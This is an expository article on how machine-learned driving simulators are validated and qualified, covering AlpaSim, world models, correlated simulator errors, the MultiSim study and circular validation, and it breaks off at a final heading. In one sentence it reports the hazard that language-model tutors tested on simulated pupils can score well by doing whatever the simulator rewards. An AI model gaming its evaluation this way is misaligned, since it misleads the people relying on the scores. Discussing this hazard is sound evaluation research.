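# Qualifying machine-learned simulators that are used to validate AI systems

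## Learned simulators and what qualifying one means

A simulator is a program that imitates an environment so that engineers can test a system without running it in the real environment. Developers of driving software and robot controllers have used simulators for decades, partly because simulated crashes don't injure anyone. In a classical simulator, engineers write the equations for how a car brakes or how an arm pushes a box, and artists build the scenery. In a learned simulator, at least one part that affects the test result is learned from data instead. Several of the newest driving simulators are learned, and some generate every image the tested car receives.

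Engineers use simulated tests to assess the safety or performance of an AI system, called the system under test. Each test produces a verdict, which may be "safe", "unsafe" or a score. Whether they should rely on that verdict depends on the simulator, so the simulator must be assessed too. Qualifying a simulator means reaching a documented judgement that engineers may rely on it for a stated purpose within stated limits.

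### One closed-loop test, step by step

AlpaSim, an open-source driving simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA, suits a walk-through because its parts run as separate programs. NVIDIA lists a driver (the slot for the system under test), a renderer that draws what the car's cameras would see, a traffic simulator, a controller and a physics service, with a runtime that coordinates them. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report on one possible renderer, describes a batch of tests in AlpaSim on 501 recorded scenes. A single run has these steps:

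1. The runtime loads a street scene from a real drive, with the map, the other road users and the car's starting position. The renderer supplies the first camera images.
2. The driving system takes in the images and returns an action, in this case a short planned path.
3. The controller and the physics service move the car along that path. The traffic simulator moves everybody else, and the runtime updates its record of where everything is.
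4. The renderer draws the view from the car's new position, and the cycle starts again at step 2. One cycle covers 533 milliseconds of simulated time and a run lasts 20 seconds, so the driving system plans about 37 times.
5. A scoring rule counts incidents, meaning collisions and departures from the road. The count is the verdict.

Engineers call this a closed-loop test, because the system's actions change what the simulator shows it next. In an open-loop test, the system receives the same recorded images whatever it does. The difference matters because small errors add up. A car that drifts slightly gets a slightly different view of the road, plans from that view, and may drift further. Some benchmarks fall in between. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one, NAVSIM v2, in which a second round of synthetic images depends on what the system did in the first.

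Step 2 usually contains a learned model, the system under test, but any of the other steps can have a learned part too, most commonly the renderer. AlpaSim comes with a neural renderer called NuRec, which OmniDreams can replace. The choice of renderer can change the test. OmniDreams produces images in batches, and the 533-millisecond interval is the length of one batch, whereas the usual protocol for these driving systems has them plan ten times a second.

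Traffic can also be learned. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting the driving software openpilot, used a track of a 2026 AlpaSim competition for its tests. In that track, the other vehicles replay the log, so their behavior is not learned. They also cannot react to the tested car, for example by braking, as a trained driver model could. Equations normally determine the tested car's motion, but a model that predicts the next camera image directly from the last image and the driving command learns that motion too.

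AlpaSim uses geometry to score driving. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that it checks for collisions and off-road driving on a mesh of the ground and a map, while the neural images go to the driving system. A simulator that produces only video has no such geometry, so another trained model may be needed to infer what happened. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) used such a model to recover a car's path from generated footage. On real footage, the model's average error was 0.77 metres, about a fifth of the width of an American lane. Hand-written scoring rules also involve choices. The OmniDreams tests count an incident only while the car is within 4 metres of the real car's path, so they leave out a crash 5 metres from that path.

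### How much of the simulator is learned

The smallest step from an engineered simulator towards a learned one is to replace a single component with a trained network. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that popular platforms such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded tracks. One of these rules, the Intelligent Driver Model, computes how a driver follows the car ahead. It captures overall traffic patterns but poorly reproduces how much individual drivers vary. The simplest learned alternative is behaviour cloning. Developers record many situations and the action a human driver took in each, then adjust a network until the average difference between its actions and the recorded ones is as small as they can make it. Copies of the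 network can then drive the surrounding cars. A learned sensor model also replaces one component. The simulator computes where everything is, and a network turns that into a camera image or a lidar scan (lidar measures distance with laser light).

Neural reconstruction fits a 3D representation of a street to the sensor recordings of one real drive, and can then draw the street from positions the recording car never occupied. The two main techniques are neural radiance fields (NeRF) and 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from many soft, coloured blobs. AlpaSim's first release included roughly 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each. Reconstruction keeps the simulation tied to a real place, and engineers can partly check the images against the original recording. But when the tested car strays far from the recorded path, the images blur, show ghosting and lose content.

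Developers sometimes add a second network to repair this damage. NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams to do this, using pairs of damaged and clean images. Learned parts can also be switched on or off between runs of the same simulator. In NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the competition mentioned above, the organisers planned to leave a diffusion model (a type of image generator) called Harmonizer off for the initial runs, then switch it on for the final runs of only one of the two tracks.

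A fully generative world model does not need a reconstruction of the place. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a learned or hybrid model that takes the history of an interaction and, optionally, a sequence of candidate actions, and predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may change. For testing, the useful form is an estimate of *p*(*o′* | *o*, *a*), the probability of each possible next observation *o′* given the current observation *o* and the action *a*. The simulator samples a next observation, receives the system's next action, and repeats.

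A simulator described as "fully generative" can still rely on conventional software. NVIDIA trained OmniDreams on about 21,000 hours of driving. The model works from a first image, a text prompt that sets details such as weather and time of day, a memory of earlier frames, and a schematic drawing of lanes and boxes. The drawing comes from the simulator's record of the scene, so the network generates the images while conventional software tracks where the cars are. Vista and Epona, the two driving world models that Oefinger and colleagues examined, instead take a path for the tested car and generate the resulting video, including the behavior of other road users.

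Systems that work through text need a different kind of simulator. To test an AI agent that handles airline bookings, for example, developers can use one language model to write the customer's messages and another to generate the booking system's responses. Apart from these learned models, the simulator may consist only of a written instruction and a scoring rule.

### Why developers use them

The traditional reasons for using simulation are to reduce cost and risk. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, give both reasons for using engineered robot simulators such as Gazebo and MuJoCo. Learned simulators could also produce more realistic images and behaviour, as well as situations that rarely occur on the road.

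Waymo (2026), the driverless-taxi company, introduced its Waymo World Model in February 2026 with an emphasis on simulating rare events. Its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously but have encountered few tornadoes, elephants or broken-down trucks facing the wrong way. The model builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar as well as camera data. Engineers can also use the model to rerun a recorded drive with a different decision, for instance to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded.

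NVIDIA gives similar reasons for moving from reconstruction to generation, citing storms, a mattress on top of a car, and pedestrians who respond to an approaching vehicle. Both companies are describing their own products, using clips they chose, and a convincing picture of a tornado is weak evidence of how a car would fare in one. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that generation takes much more computing than reconstruction; the four-camera version reached its top speed of 105 frames a second on 16 high-end processors. But generation takes less preparation, since each new scene needs one starting image and a schematic map, while reconstruction needs synchronised recordings from several cameras.

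### Verification, validation, accreditation and qualification

Everyday speech treats these words as near-synonyms, but simulation engineers separate them.

- **Verification** is the check that a simulator does what its specification says. The code solves the intended equations, and the scoring rule counts what it should count.
- **Validation** is the check that the simulator agrees with the real world closely enough for its intended use.
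- **Accreditation** is a decision: a person or body with the authority to do so accepts the simulator for a particular use.
- **Qualification** is the documented judgement that engineers may rely on the simulator for a stated purpose within stated limits. It draws on verification and validation, and need not come from an official body. Standards for safety-critical software also speak of "tool qualification" in a narrower sense, for the programs that developers use to build or check a product.

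The word "validation" causes some confusion because it applies at two levels. A run in AlpaSim may be part of validating a car, but AlpaSim itself needs to be validated before that run provides much evidence about the car.

How much realism a simulator needs, and in which parts, depends on its intended use. The University of York's *Using simulation*, a page of guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, gives the example of a simulation for testing a car's sensing. It must reproduce the raw data of real sensors in detail and model environmental effects accurately, but it does not need a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. For a test of emergency braking on a wet road, the vehicle model would matter a great deal.

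A simulator can pass verification and still fail validation. A programmer can confirm that an implementation of the Intelligent Driver Model matches its equations, but the model will still be unfit for a test that depends on differences between individual drivers.

The AlpaSim competition is an example of the opposite problem. Its scenes come from real drives, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* treats NuRec's images as a strong stand-in for the real recording as long as the car stays near the original path, though this is the developer's own judgement. The scoring code had faults that better images would not have fixed, and these were failures of verification. In some scenes it could report violations even when the car followed the path that the real car had driven. On one of the two tracks, the off-road calculation was not switched on. On October 22, 2026, NVIDIA and its fellow organisers announced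 a correction for false failures under a "lateral corridor" rule, along with re-evaluated results and new leaderboards.

Verification is more limited for a trained network. Engineers can check the training code and the interfaces, but no specification lists what each of the network's internal numbers should be, so most of the evidence about the network has to come from validation.

### Operational design domain and training envelope

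Qualification holds within stated limits, and a learned simulator has a kind of limit that engineered systems do not. The familiar kind is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions engineers designed a system to operate in, such as types of road, weather and speeds. The makers of a driverless car choose its ODD and write it down, so a reader can look up whether it includes snow on a motorway.

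The training envelope is the range of situations and actions that a learned simulator's training data covers. Oefinger and colleagues call its boundary statistical rather than specified by design. Engineers have to estimate the boundary from the data, and then estimate for each test whether the simulation has stayed inside it.

The envelope also depends on what the tested system does. The training footage for OmniDreams came from cars driven by test drivers in 15 countries in North America, Europe and Asia. Test drivers seldom swerve at speed towards a parked lorry. A faulty driving system might do so on a dry, ordinary street well inside its ODD, and the simulator would then have to predict the consequences of an action that appears rarely or never in its training data. In the notation used earlier, the estimate of *p*(*o′* | *o*, *a*) is reliable only for combinations of *o* and *a* that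 occurred in the data. It is harmless for the footage to include conditions, such as snow, in which the tested car will never drive.

Oefinger and colleagues propose a ladder of evidence for world models. One rung requires a simulator to detect when a test has left the training envelope and to give no verdict there. They add that no protocol yet defines such an envelope and reliably detects departures from it across different kinds of robot.

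## Whether a simulator can be independent of AI

Requiring simulators for AI systems to contain no AI would remove the risk of running them outside the conditions they were trained on. In *Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*, Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues treat whether a test tool is independent of AI as the first question in certifying it. They wrote for PRISSMA, a French research project on the safety of automated road transport that ran from 2021 to 2024. They assume that the tool does contain AI, because that brings it closer to the application it evaluates. Engineers then use one AI-based product to qualify another, which they call a "repeated loop".

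A simulator can be "independent" in at least five senses. It may contain no learned parts, be trained on different data, use a different family of model, or come from different developers. Its errors may also be statistically unrelated to those of whatever engineers use alongside it. A safety claim that counts two checks as better than one requires unrelated errors, and the other kinds of independence matter mostly because they give some reason to expect them.

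A simulator can be independent of the system under test without being independent of a second simulator, and vice versa. Independence from the system under test makes the two less likely to have the same blind spots. Two simulators that are independent of each other can be used to check each other.

### A simulator with no learned parts

Many simulators use AI for some functions but not others. *Definition of Interfaces and Simulation Environment*, another PRISSMA report, by Gruyer, Gava and colleagues, describes most simulation engines then on the market as using physical models, without AI, to produce sensor data. Developers used AI in these engines only to fill scenes with objects and to control the behaviour of moving actors.

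Whether a simulator is independent of AI can depend on the test, so engineers have to trace, for each test, which parts can affect the result. Suppose an engineered simulator has pedestrians that follow a learned model. A test of whether a car stays in its lane on an empty road involves no pedestrians, so the learned model cannot affect the result. In a test of whether the car brakes for somebody stepping off the kerb, the learned model determines when that person steps out and whether they hesitate, so it can affect the result.

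Fitted constants are a milder problem than learned weights. The Intelligent Driver Model has a handful of parameters, such as the time gap a driver prefers to keep, and engineers can fit them to recorded traffic. But people wrote the equation, and a reader can judge whether a gap of 1.5 seconds is plausible. Nobody can judge each of the millions of weights in a neural network that way, even if the network was fitted to the same recordings.

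The main argument for leaving AI out of a simulator is that engineers can then inspect it and check it part by part. Oefinger and colleagues point out that engineers can compare an engineered sensor model with physics or recorded data, then measure, bound and report the remaining gap. PRISSMA's researchers did this for several parts of their simulators. They photographed test charts with three real cameras, simulated the same shots on a digital copy of the test bench, and calculated the error in lens distortion and vignetting (the darkening towards the edges of an image). For satellite positioning, they compared the spread of simulated position errors with the spread they measured using a GPS receiver. Their rain models start from a published law for how many drops of each size fall at a given rainfall rate.

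Oefinger and colleagues call the corresponding gap for a generative world model "immeasurable", since no recording exists of a future that the model made up. This seems too strong, because their own ladder of evidence ends with a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes. They therefore accept that engineers can measure the gap for whole tests. But engineers can no longer measure it one part at a time.

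One reply to the argument from inspection is that the people running the tests often can't inspect the simulator in practice. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, note that testers generally use a simulator as supplied and can't debug it, let alone repair it. Another reply is that a simulator can give wrong results even if parts such as its camera and vehicle models are accurate. For example, delays in the communication between the simulator and the driving system can change a result. Sorokin and colleagues ran one lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road, with three bends, in three engineered simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two, so for any given real car, either the pass or the two failures must be wrong.

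The main argument against an AI-free simulator is that some things are very hard to write by hand. Human behaviour is the obvious example, given the weakness that Rahmani and colleagues found in rule-based traffic. A driving system might do well among simulated drivers who all keep a sensible distance, then fail when an impatient driver cuts in. Replacing a learned driver model with a simple rule avoids the model's errors but introduces the rule's own, which may be larger.

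Raw sensor data is the other difficulty, because somebody has to specify how low sun looks on wet asphalt through a dirty lens. PRISSMA's researchers tried using generative AI to make images from Pro-SiVIC, an engineered simulator, more realistic. The images showed two French test tracks, including scenes in fog and rain. In their interface report, Gruyer and colleagues write that the images still had to be made consistent in space and from one frame to the next, and that processing took too long. Consistency matters for testing because, if the generative AI makes a kerb shift between frames, a driving system that works well may brake for it.

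Few tests need realism everywhere, so developers can use learned parts where handwritten ones do badly and keep engineered code for vehicle motion, collision geometry and scoring. They can then repeat a test with rule-based pedestrians instead of learned ones. If the verdict changes, it depends on the pedestrian model, and that model needs its own evidence. If the verdict doesn't change, they have some reason to worry less, although both models could be wrong in the same way. Rahmani and colleagues also review an intermediate approach, in which researchers build theories of human attention and risk perception, or vehicle physics, into a learned model. This rules out some absurd behaviour, but developers still have to validate the model.

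A general ban on learned parts in simulators is hard to justify. An engineered part is usually easier to check, and developers should prefer one where it is accurate enough. Where it isn't, they have to choose between an engineered part whose error they can describe and a learned part whose error may be smaller but is harder to describe.

### Different data, models and developers

Suppose two teams each train a driving world model on the same fleet's recordings. One model generates a whole clip at a time and the other generates single frames. Both learned from the same cameras, mounted at the same height, in the same cities, with the same careful drivers, so their training data has the same gaps. The models may still make the same predictions about situations in those gaps, but that would be little evidence that the predictions are correct.

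The same thing can happen between a simulator and the system under test. If the fleet never passed a horse-drawn carriage, a driving system trained on its recordings may not recognise one, and a simulator trained on the same recordings is unlikely to generate one. Tests in that simulator would probably miss the problem because no carriage would appear.

Using different recordings helps only if the recordings have different gaps. A second fleet in another country would record new road signs and weather, but its drivers would seldom swerve at speed either. Separate teams may also use the same recordings. Rahmani and colleagues list a few public collections, including the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, Argoverse and nuPlan, that researchers use to develop and compare models of road users.

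Using different model families doesn't guarantee different errors. Vista and Epona, the two world models that Oefinger and colleagues tested, differ in architecture, training data and size, but both did poorly when told to make the car start from rest or come to a stop. The two models may share a weakness. However, the researchers used one trained network to identify the manoeuvres in both models' videos, and they say that its unclear boundaries between categories may have lowered both scores, which would be a shared measurement error. With one pair of models and 50 clips per manoeuvre, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

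Having different developers build the simulator and the product addresses another set of problems. Systems engineers call a simulator an "enabling system", something they need to develop a product but that is absent when people use it. Gruyer and colleagues report in the methodology report that a product's developers commonly try to build its enabling systems too, but write careful requirements only for the product. A separate team with its own requirements would be less likely to carry a misunderstanding about the product into the simulator.

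Separate organisations can buy or download the same components for their simulators. Among the simulators that Sorokin and colleagues used, Udacity began as a teaching tool and Donkey belongs to a framework for building small self-driving cars. But both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so a flaw in that engine could affect both. Developers who follow the same practices can also make the same mistakes without sharing any code.

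### Errors that are statistically unrelated

A common-cause error is a single flaw, for example in shared data, that makes two supposedly separate checks fail together. Some simple arithmetic shows how much damage it can do. Suppose that a driving system has a real fault and that each of two simulators has a probability of 0.1 of missing it. If their errors are unrelated, the probability that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

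*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability that one simulator misses the fault. With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055.

| Correlation between the simulators' errors | Probability that both miss the fault | Probability that the second misses it, if the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the simulators' errors nearly doubles the number of faults that both miss. At 0.5, the second simulator still reduces the risk, but an engineer who assumed unrelated errors would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of more than five.

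Adding more simulators may not help much. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, a shared flaw made them behave as a single simulator half the time and they behaved independently the other half. Three simulators would then all miss the fault with a probability of 0.0505, compared with 0.001 if their errors were unrelated. That probability would stay above 0.05 however many simulators the engineers added.

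Errors can also be correlated between two simulators that share nothing, because some faults are harder to reproduce than others. Suppose four-fifths of a system's faults appear in dry daylight, where each simulator misses 1% of them, and one-fifth appear only in rain at night, where each misses 46%. Each simulator then misses 10% of faults overall. If their errors are independent within each kind of weather, the probability that both miss a given fault is about 4.2%. Engineers who multiplied the two averages would estimate 1%, too low by a factor of about four, even if the simulators had separate data, models and developers.

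Engineers therefore have to measure whether the simulators' errors are unrelated, which takes a lot of work. They can't learn about joint misses from the simulators alone, since a fault that both miss looks the same as no fault. They need a set of known faults, either found in real driving or planted. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 faults are missed by both simulators, they would need to test about 300 known faults without a single joint miss. Those faults would also have to resemble the ones that matter on the road, or engineers would learn little about a real system.

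How much independence a safety claim needs depends on the claim. A developer who argues that the chance of a missed fault is one in a hundred because two simulators found nothing needs the simulators' errors to be unrelated, or a direct measurement of how often both simulators miss the same fault. A developer who relies on one simulator with a known miss rate doesn't need to compare its errors with another simulator's, but must have measured the rate on faults like those of the system under test. A simulator that catches 90% of faults in general could catch far fewer in a system that learned from the same recordings as the simulator.

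### Three simulators and a lane-keeping car

Sorokin and colleagues tested whether combining simulators gives more reliable results. Their method, MultiSim, runs every test road in two simulators while it searches for roads on which a driving system fails. They tried all three pairings of Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG, which models the car as a deformable body. All three simulators are engineered rather than learned, so the experiment concerns differences between simulators in general.

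The systems under test were three neural networks for keeping a car in its lane. DAVE-2 is a convolutional network, ViT uses a transformer, and TCP combines the camera image with points along the planned path. The researchers searched for test roads with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random roads, keeps the most promising, and recombines and alters them. It favoured roads on which the car strayed far from the lane centre in both simulators, roads on which the two simulators gave similar results, and roads unlike those it had already tried. The car failed if it strayed more than 2.2 metres from the lane centre. Each search lasted six hours for DAVE-2 and ViT and three and a half hours for TCP. The researchers ran ten searches for DAVE-2 and six for each of the others.

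The researchers then took a sample of the failing roads, with different curvatures and numbers of turns, and ran each one five times in the third simulator, which the search had not used. They counted a failure as "valid" only if the car failed all five times. They assume that a failure in all three simulators comes from a defect in the driving system, and that a failure in only some of them comes from the simulator.

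On average, 70% of the failures that MultiSim found were valid by this definition. An earlier method called digital siblings, which searches in two simulators separately and then runs the roads from each in the other, reached 65%. Searching in a single simulator reached 47%. Part of the advantage over a single simulator comes from how the researchers counted. MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to be checked in only one more, while failures from a single simulator had to be checked in two more. The comparison with digital siblings, where the difference is 5 percentage points, is fairer.

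Results also varied widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. BeamNG with Donkey reached 99% for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT but only about 25% for TCP. BeamNG with Udacity reached 80% for TCP but 55% for DAVE-2. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that BeamNG and Donkey differ most in physics, which exposes control faults, while BeamNG and Udacity differ most in how they draw the scene, which exposes perception faults. Whatever the cause, a team can't choose one pair and reuse it for every system, because a pair that works well for some systems can do badly for another.

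For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair did, along with many more that the other simulators did not confirm. Single simulators also found their first valid failure sooner for that system, after 22–26% of the search time compared with 35–56% for the pairs. The main benefit of the pairs was fewer false leads for engineers to investigate.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict when two simulators would disagree, and skipped any road with a predicted probability of disagreement above 0.7. With BeamNG and Donkey, this raised the valid share for TCP from 26% to 44% but lowered it for DAVE-2 from 99% to 93%. It also reintroduced a learned component into a test of AI-free simulators, because the classifier, though not part of any simulator, determines which roads get a verdict.

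### What agreement between simulators cannot show

The study didn't test a real car, so it can't show that failures found in all three simulators would also happen on a road. The simulators were also not fully separate, because two of them run on Unity. Whenever the search used BeamNG with one Unity simulator, the final check used the other. This may have raised the rate of agreement, although the 25% rate for TCP shows that a shared engine doesn't guarantee agreement. The driving systems were also trained on images recorded in all three simulators while an automatic controller drove, so they had already seen images from the simulator used for the final check, even though the search had not used it. A weakness learned from the controller's driving could therefore appear in all three simulators, and a real car with different training might not have it.

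Failures that only one simulator produces are harder to judge. On some roads with a short segment before a left turn, DAVE-2 moved into the left lane in BeamNG but stayed in its own lane in Donkey. The researchers define such a failure as invalid. But BeamNG might be the only one of the three simulators that models the relevant physics correctly, in which case the majority would be wrong. The classifier predicted disagreements mostly on borderline roads, between those where the car clearly failed and those where it clearly passed. Small simulator errors matter most on these roads, and a developer would most like to know the right answer there.

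The chance of missing a fault also depends on how engineers combine the simulators' verdicts. The figure of 0.055 in the earlier example assumes that they act on a failure in either simulator. If they act only when both report it, as in MultiSim, they overlook the fault whenever either simulator misses it. This has a probability of 0.145 with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.19 with unrelated errors, both worse than using one simulator. Requiring agreement makes sense for a team that wants to focus on failures that are probably real. To support a claim that a system is safe, the team should instead investigate a failure in any simulator until it can explain it.

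Agreement between simulators that a system passes is even weaker evidence. Sorokin and colleagues reran more than 6,000 failing tests but no passing ones, so their results can't show how often two simulators both pass a system that would fail in a third. Estimating how often both pass a system that would fail on a road would require tests with a physical car. These could start inexpensively with Donkey's framework for small self-driving cars, though tests of a model car on a painted track would establish little about a full-sized car in traffic.

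## The repeat loop when simulator and tested system are both learned

If engineers can't do without learned parts in a simulator, they have to validate them, and this leads to the repeat loop that PRISSMA's researchers described, with one AI-based product qualifying another. The argument behind the loop has five premises:

1. Engineers cannot validate an AI system without testing it in a simulator.
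2. The simulator is learned.
3. A learned simulator needs validation too, for everything that the tested system might do in it.
4. Only another learned artefact, such as a second simulator or a trained scoring model, can carry out that validation.
5. A test result counts as evidence only if engineers have already validated whatever produced it.

If all five premises are true, validating the second artefact requires a third, and validation either never ends or returns to an artefact that engineers have already used. Real projects end, so in practice a team stops at something nobody has validated. To justify stopping there, the team has to show that one of the premises is false in its case. An AI-free simulator would make premise 2 false, but it would be less accurate for many tests.

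Part of the difficulty has nothing to do with machine learning. Wagner, Groh and colleagues object that existing approaches to assessing automated cars before they go on sale all rely on simulations that nobody can validate as a whole.

### An endless series, a circle and a learned instrument

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an endless series of evaluators of AI models, each checked by a new one. Every evaluator, whether a person or a language model, fails to tell some inputs apart, so its verdicts can't depend on the differences between them. For example, a scoring model that can't tell a near miss from a light scrape can't check whether a simulator gets scrapes right. Finding an evaluator's limits would take another evaluator that draws finer distinctions, which has limits of its own.

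A series of learned validators, whatever its length, is worrying if engineers never compare any of them with something outside the series. A workshop checks its gauges against better gauges, and a laboratory checks those against better ones still, but that series ends at a physical standard.

Testing becomes circular when the simulator and the tested system share the same data or the same base model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a working system with this structure, in which Waymo adapts one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to three jobs. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator creates the world in which Waymo trains and tests the Driver, and the Critic grades the driving. If the foundation model had wrongly learned that pedestrians always stop for a slow-moving car, the Driver might creep towards people on a crossing, the simulated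 pedestrians would stop, and the Critic would find nothing wrong.

Waymo presents the shared base as a strength. Its cars' record on public roads also provides evidence from outside the loop, because people can notice a real collision without the Critic.

Circularity also occurs outside driving. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of tutoring software built on language models, lists "simulator–judge circularity" among the hazards of testing tutors on simulated pupils. A tutor can score well by doing whatever the simulator happens to reward.

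The loop can also arise when the measuring instrument is itself a learned model. Oefinger and colleagues used a trained network to estimate how the car moved in Vista's and Epona's videos, after checking the network on real footage. The network may be less accurate on generated footage, which can contain distortions that real footage doesn't. *No Free Checker* (2026) surveys verifiers, the programs and models that judge how well a robot did. It includes two evaluations of world models in which nobody had measured the verifier's error on generated runs. This form of the loop is the easiest to deal with, because people can watch a sample of the generated videos and compare their judgements with the network's.

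### Why a simulator validated for one driver may fail for another

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy, meaning the part of the software that decides what the car does. In a footnote they go further and call it harder than creating a safe self-driving car. The authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and their example has these steps:

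1. Engineers test a driving policy π in the simulator and in reality. Its probability of an accident is *p* in reality and *p̂* in the simulator, and the two differ by less than a tolerance ε of, say, 10⁻⁹.
2. The engineers replace π with a new policy, π′. With a probability of 10⁻⁸, π′ does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident.
3. The simulator doesn't model how people react to the odd action, so it leaves these accidents out. Its error for π′ is about 10⁻⁸, ten times the tolerance.

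The simulator was accurate for π, but this didn't guarantee that it would be accurate for π′. A standard result about simulated policies, which Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, take as their starting point, shows why. Let *J*(π) be the average score of a policy in reality and *Ĵ*(π) its average score in the simulator. Then

*J*(π) − *Ĵ*(π) = E[*b*(*s*, *a*)] / (1 − γ).

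Here *b*(*s*, *a*) is the simulator's error when the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, measured by its effect on the score. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later events count. The average E weights each combination of *s* and *a* by how often the policy produces it in reality. If π never takes the odd action, the simulator's error for that action has zero weight, and no amount of testing with π will reveal it. The weight becomes positive when π is replaced by π′, which does take that action.

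The example assumes that the engineers compare only overall accident rates and don't separately test how simulated drivers react to strange manoeuvres. It also assumes that the old policy takes the odd action so rarely that the resulting error stays below ε, and that the simulator gets people's reactions wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the last of these "rather likely" but give no evidence for it, and a learned simulator would predict some reaction, which might be correct. Finally, the example assumes that an error of 10⁻⁸ matters. It does for a team that wants no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours, but not for a team looking for faults that appear once in a thousand hours.

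Even with these assumptions, the example shows only that a validation may not carry over from one policy to the next. It takes a further step to show that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the policy. Suppose the engineers must compare simulated and real accident rates for every new policy. To do this to within 10⁻⁹, they must know the new policy's real accident rate to that precision, and then they no longer need the simulator to estimate it. They can avoid this only by validating the simulator another way, such as by testing its parts.

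### The claim that learned simulators invert trust

Oefinger and colleagues argue that generative world models reverse the usual relationship between simulator and tested system, which they call the "trust inversion". In classical testing, engineers trust the simulator and use it to examine a driving system they don't yet trust. A generative world model is itself an unverified product of training, so the simulator becomes the part in doubt. They limit the claim to fully generative models, because engineers can check a simulation reconstructed from a real street against the original recording.

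"Inversion" isn't quite the right word, because the driving system still needs validation, as Oefinger and colleagues say. The test now has two doubtful parts instead of one. Engineered simulators also deserved less trust than the claim implies. The example of π and π′ also applies to them, and three of them produced conflicting results for the same lane-keeping car.

The bigger change is that suspicious results become harder to diagnose. With an engineered simulator, engineers can, at least in principle, trace a strange crash to an equation or a setting. When both the simulator and the tested system are learned, the crash may come from either, and neither has code that explains it. One rung of Oefinger and colleagues' ladder of evidence requires engineers to attribute failures to one or the other. This would take data on real failures, which Oefinger and colleagues describe as scarce.

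A driving system with a long record on public roads could be used to test a new simulator. If the car has driven millions of miles without hitting a cyclist but hits one every hour in simulation, the simulator is probably wrong. Passing this test would justify trusting the simulator only for the situations that this version of the car gets into, and the next version might get into others.

### Measuring the real world

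The most direct way out of the loop is to compare the simulator with reality. This contradicts premise 4, that only another learned artefact can validate the simulator. Engineers can brake a real car on a wet track, measure how far it slides with a tape measure, and compare that distance with the simulator's prediction.

The main objection is the amount of real-world data needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* notes that validation mainly means comparing a model's output with observed data, but that people often use simulations because such data are sparse. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving alone would take at least a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Even that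 wouldn't be conclusive, because a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without one. The test would also have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

Engineers can instead measure events that are more frequent than crashes, such as hard braking or a safety driver taking over. They then need a reason to think a simulator that predicts these events correctly also predicts crashes correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the relationship between near-accidents and accidents stays the same in rare, difficult cases.

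Another objection is that measurements need validation too. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed that a large aluminium bar was detecting about seven gravitational-wave signals a day. Six other experiments found none, and Weber criticised all six. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, the sociologist Harry Collins concluded from the dispute that physicists couldn't tell whether a detector was good until it gave the correct result, and couldn't know the correct result without a good detector. Collins called this the "experimenters' regress".

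Some physicists tried to settle the matter by calibration, sending electrostatic pulses into the bars and comparing how sensitive the detectors were. One researcher objected that a pulse at one end of a bar isn't equivalent to a wave that acts on all of it. Philosophers still disagree about what calibration can do. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, contrasts Collins, who held that calibration alone can't validate a result, with Allan Franklin, who considers it a reasonable way to validate one, independent of how physicists interpret the result.

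Testing a learned simulator on recorded drives is a calibration of this kind. Engineers assume that the recorded drives are enough like those of the new system, and π′ breaks that assumption. The philosopher Wendy Parker, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a stricter standard, which is that the simulation would have been unlikely to give these results if the hypothesis were false. Ordinary drives don't meet this standard for odd actions, because a simulator that gets odd actions wrong could match ordinary drives just as well. A test track can meet it for some odd actions, since engineers can make a car swerve there on purpose. They also have an advantage over Weber's critics, because nobody seriously disputes that basic instruments such as tape measures work.

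### Making a narrower claim

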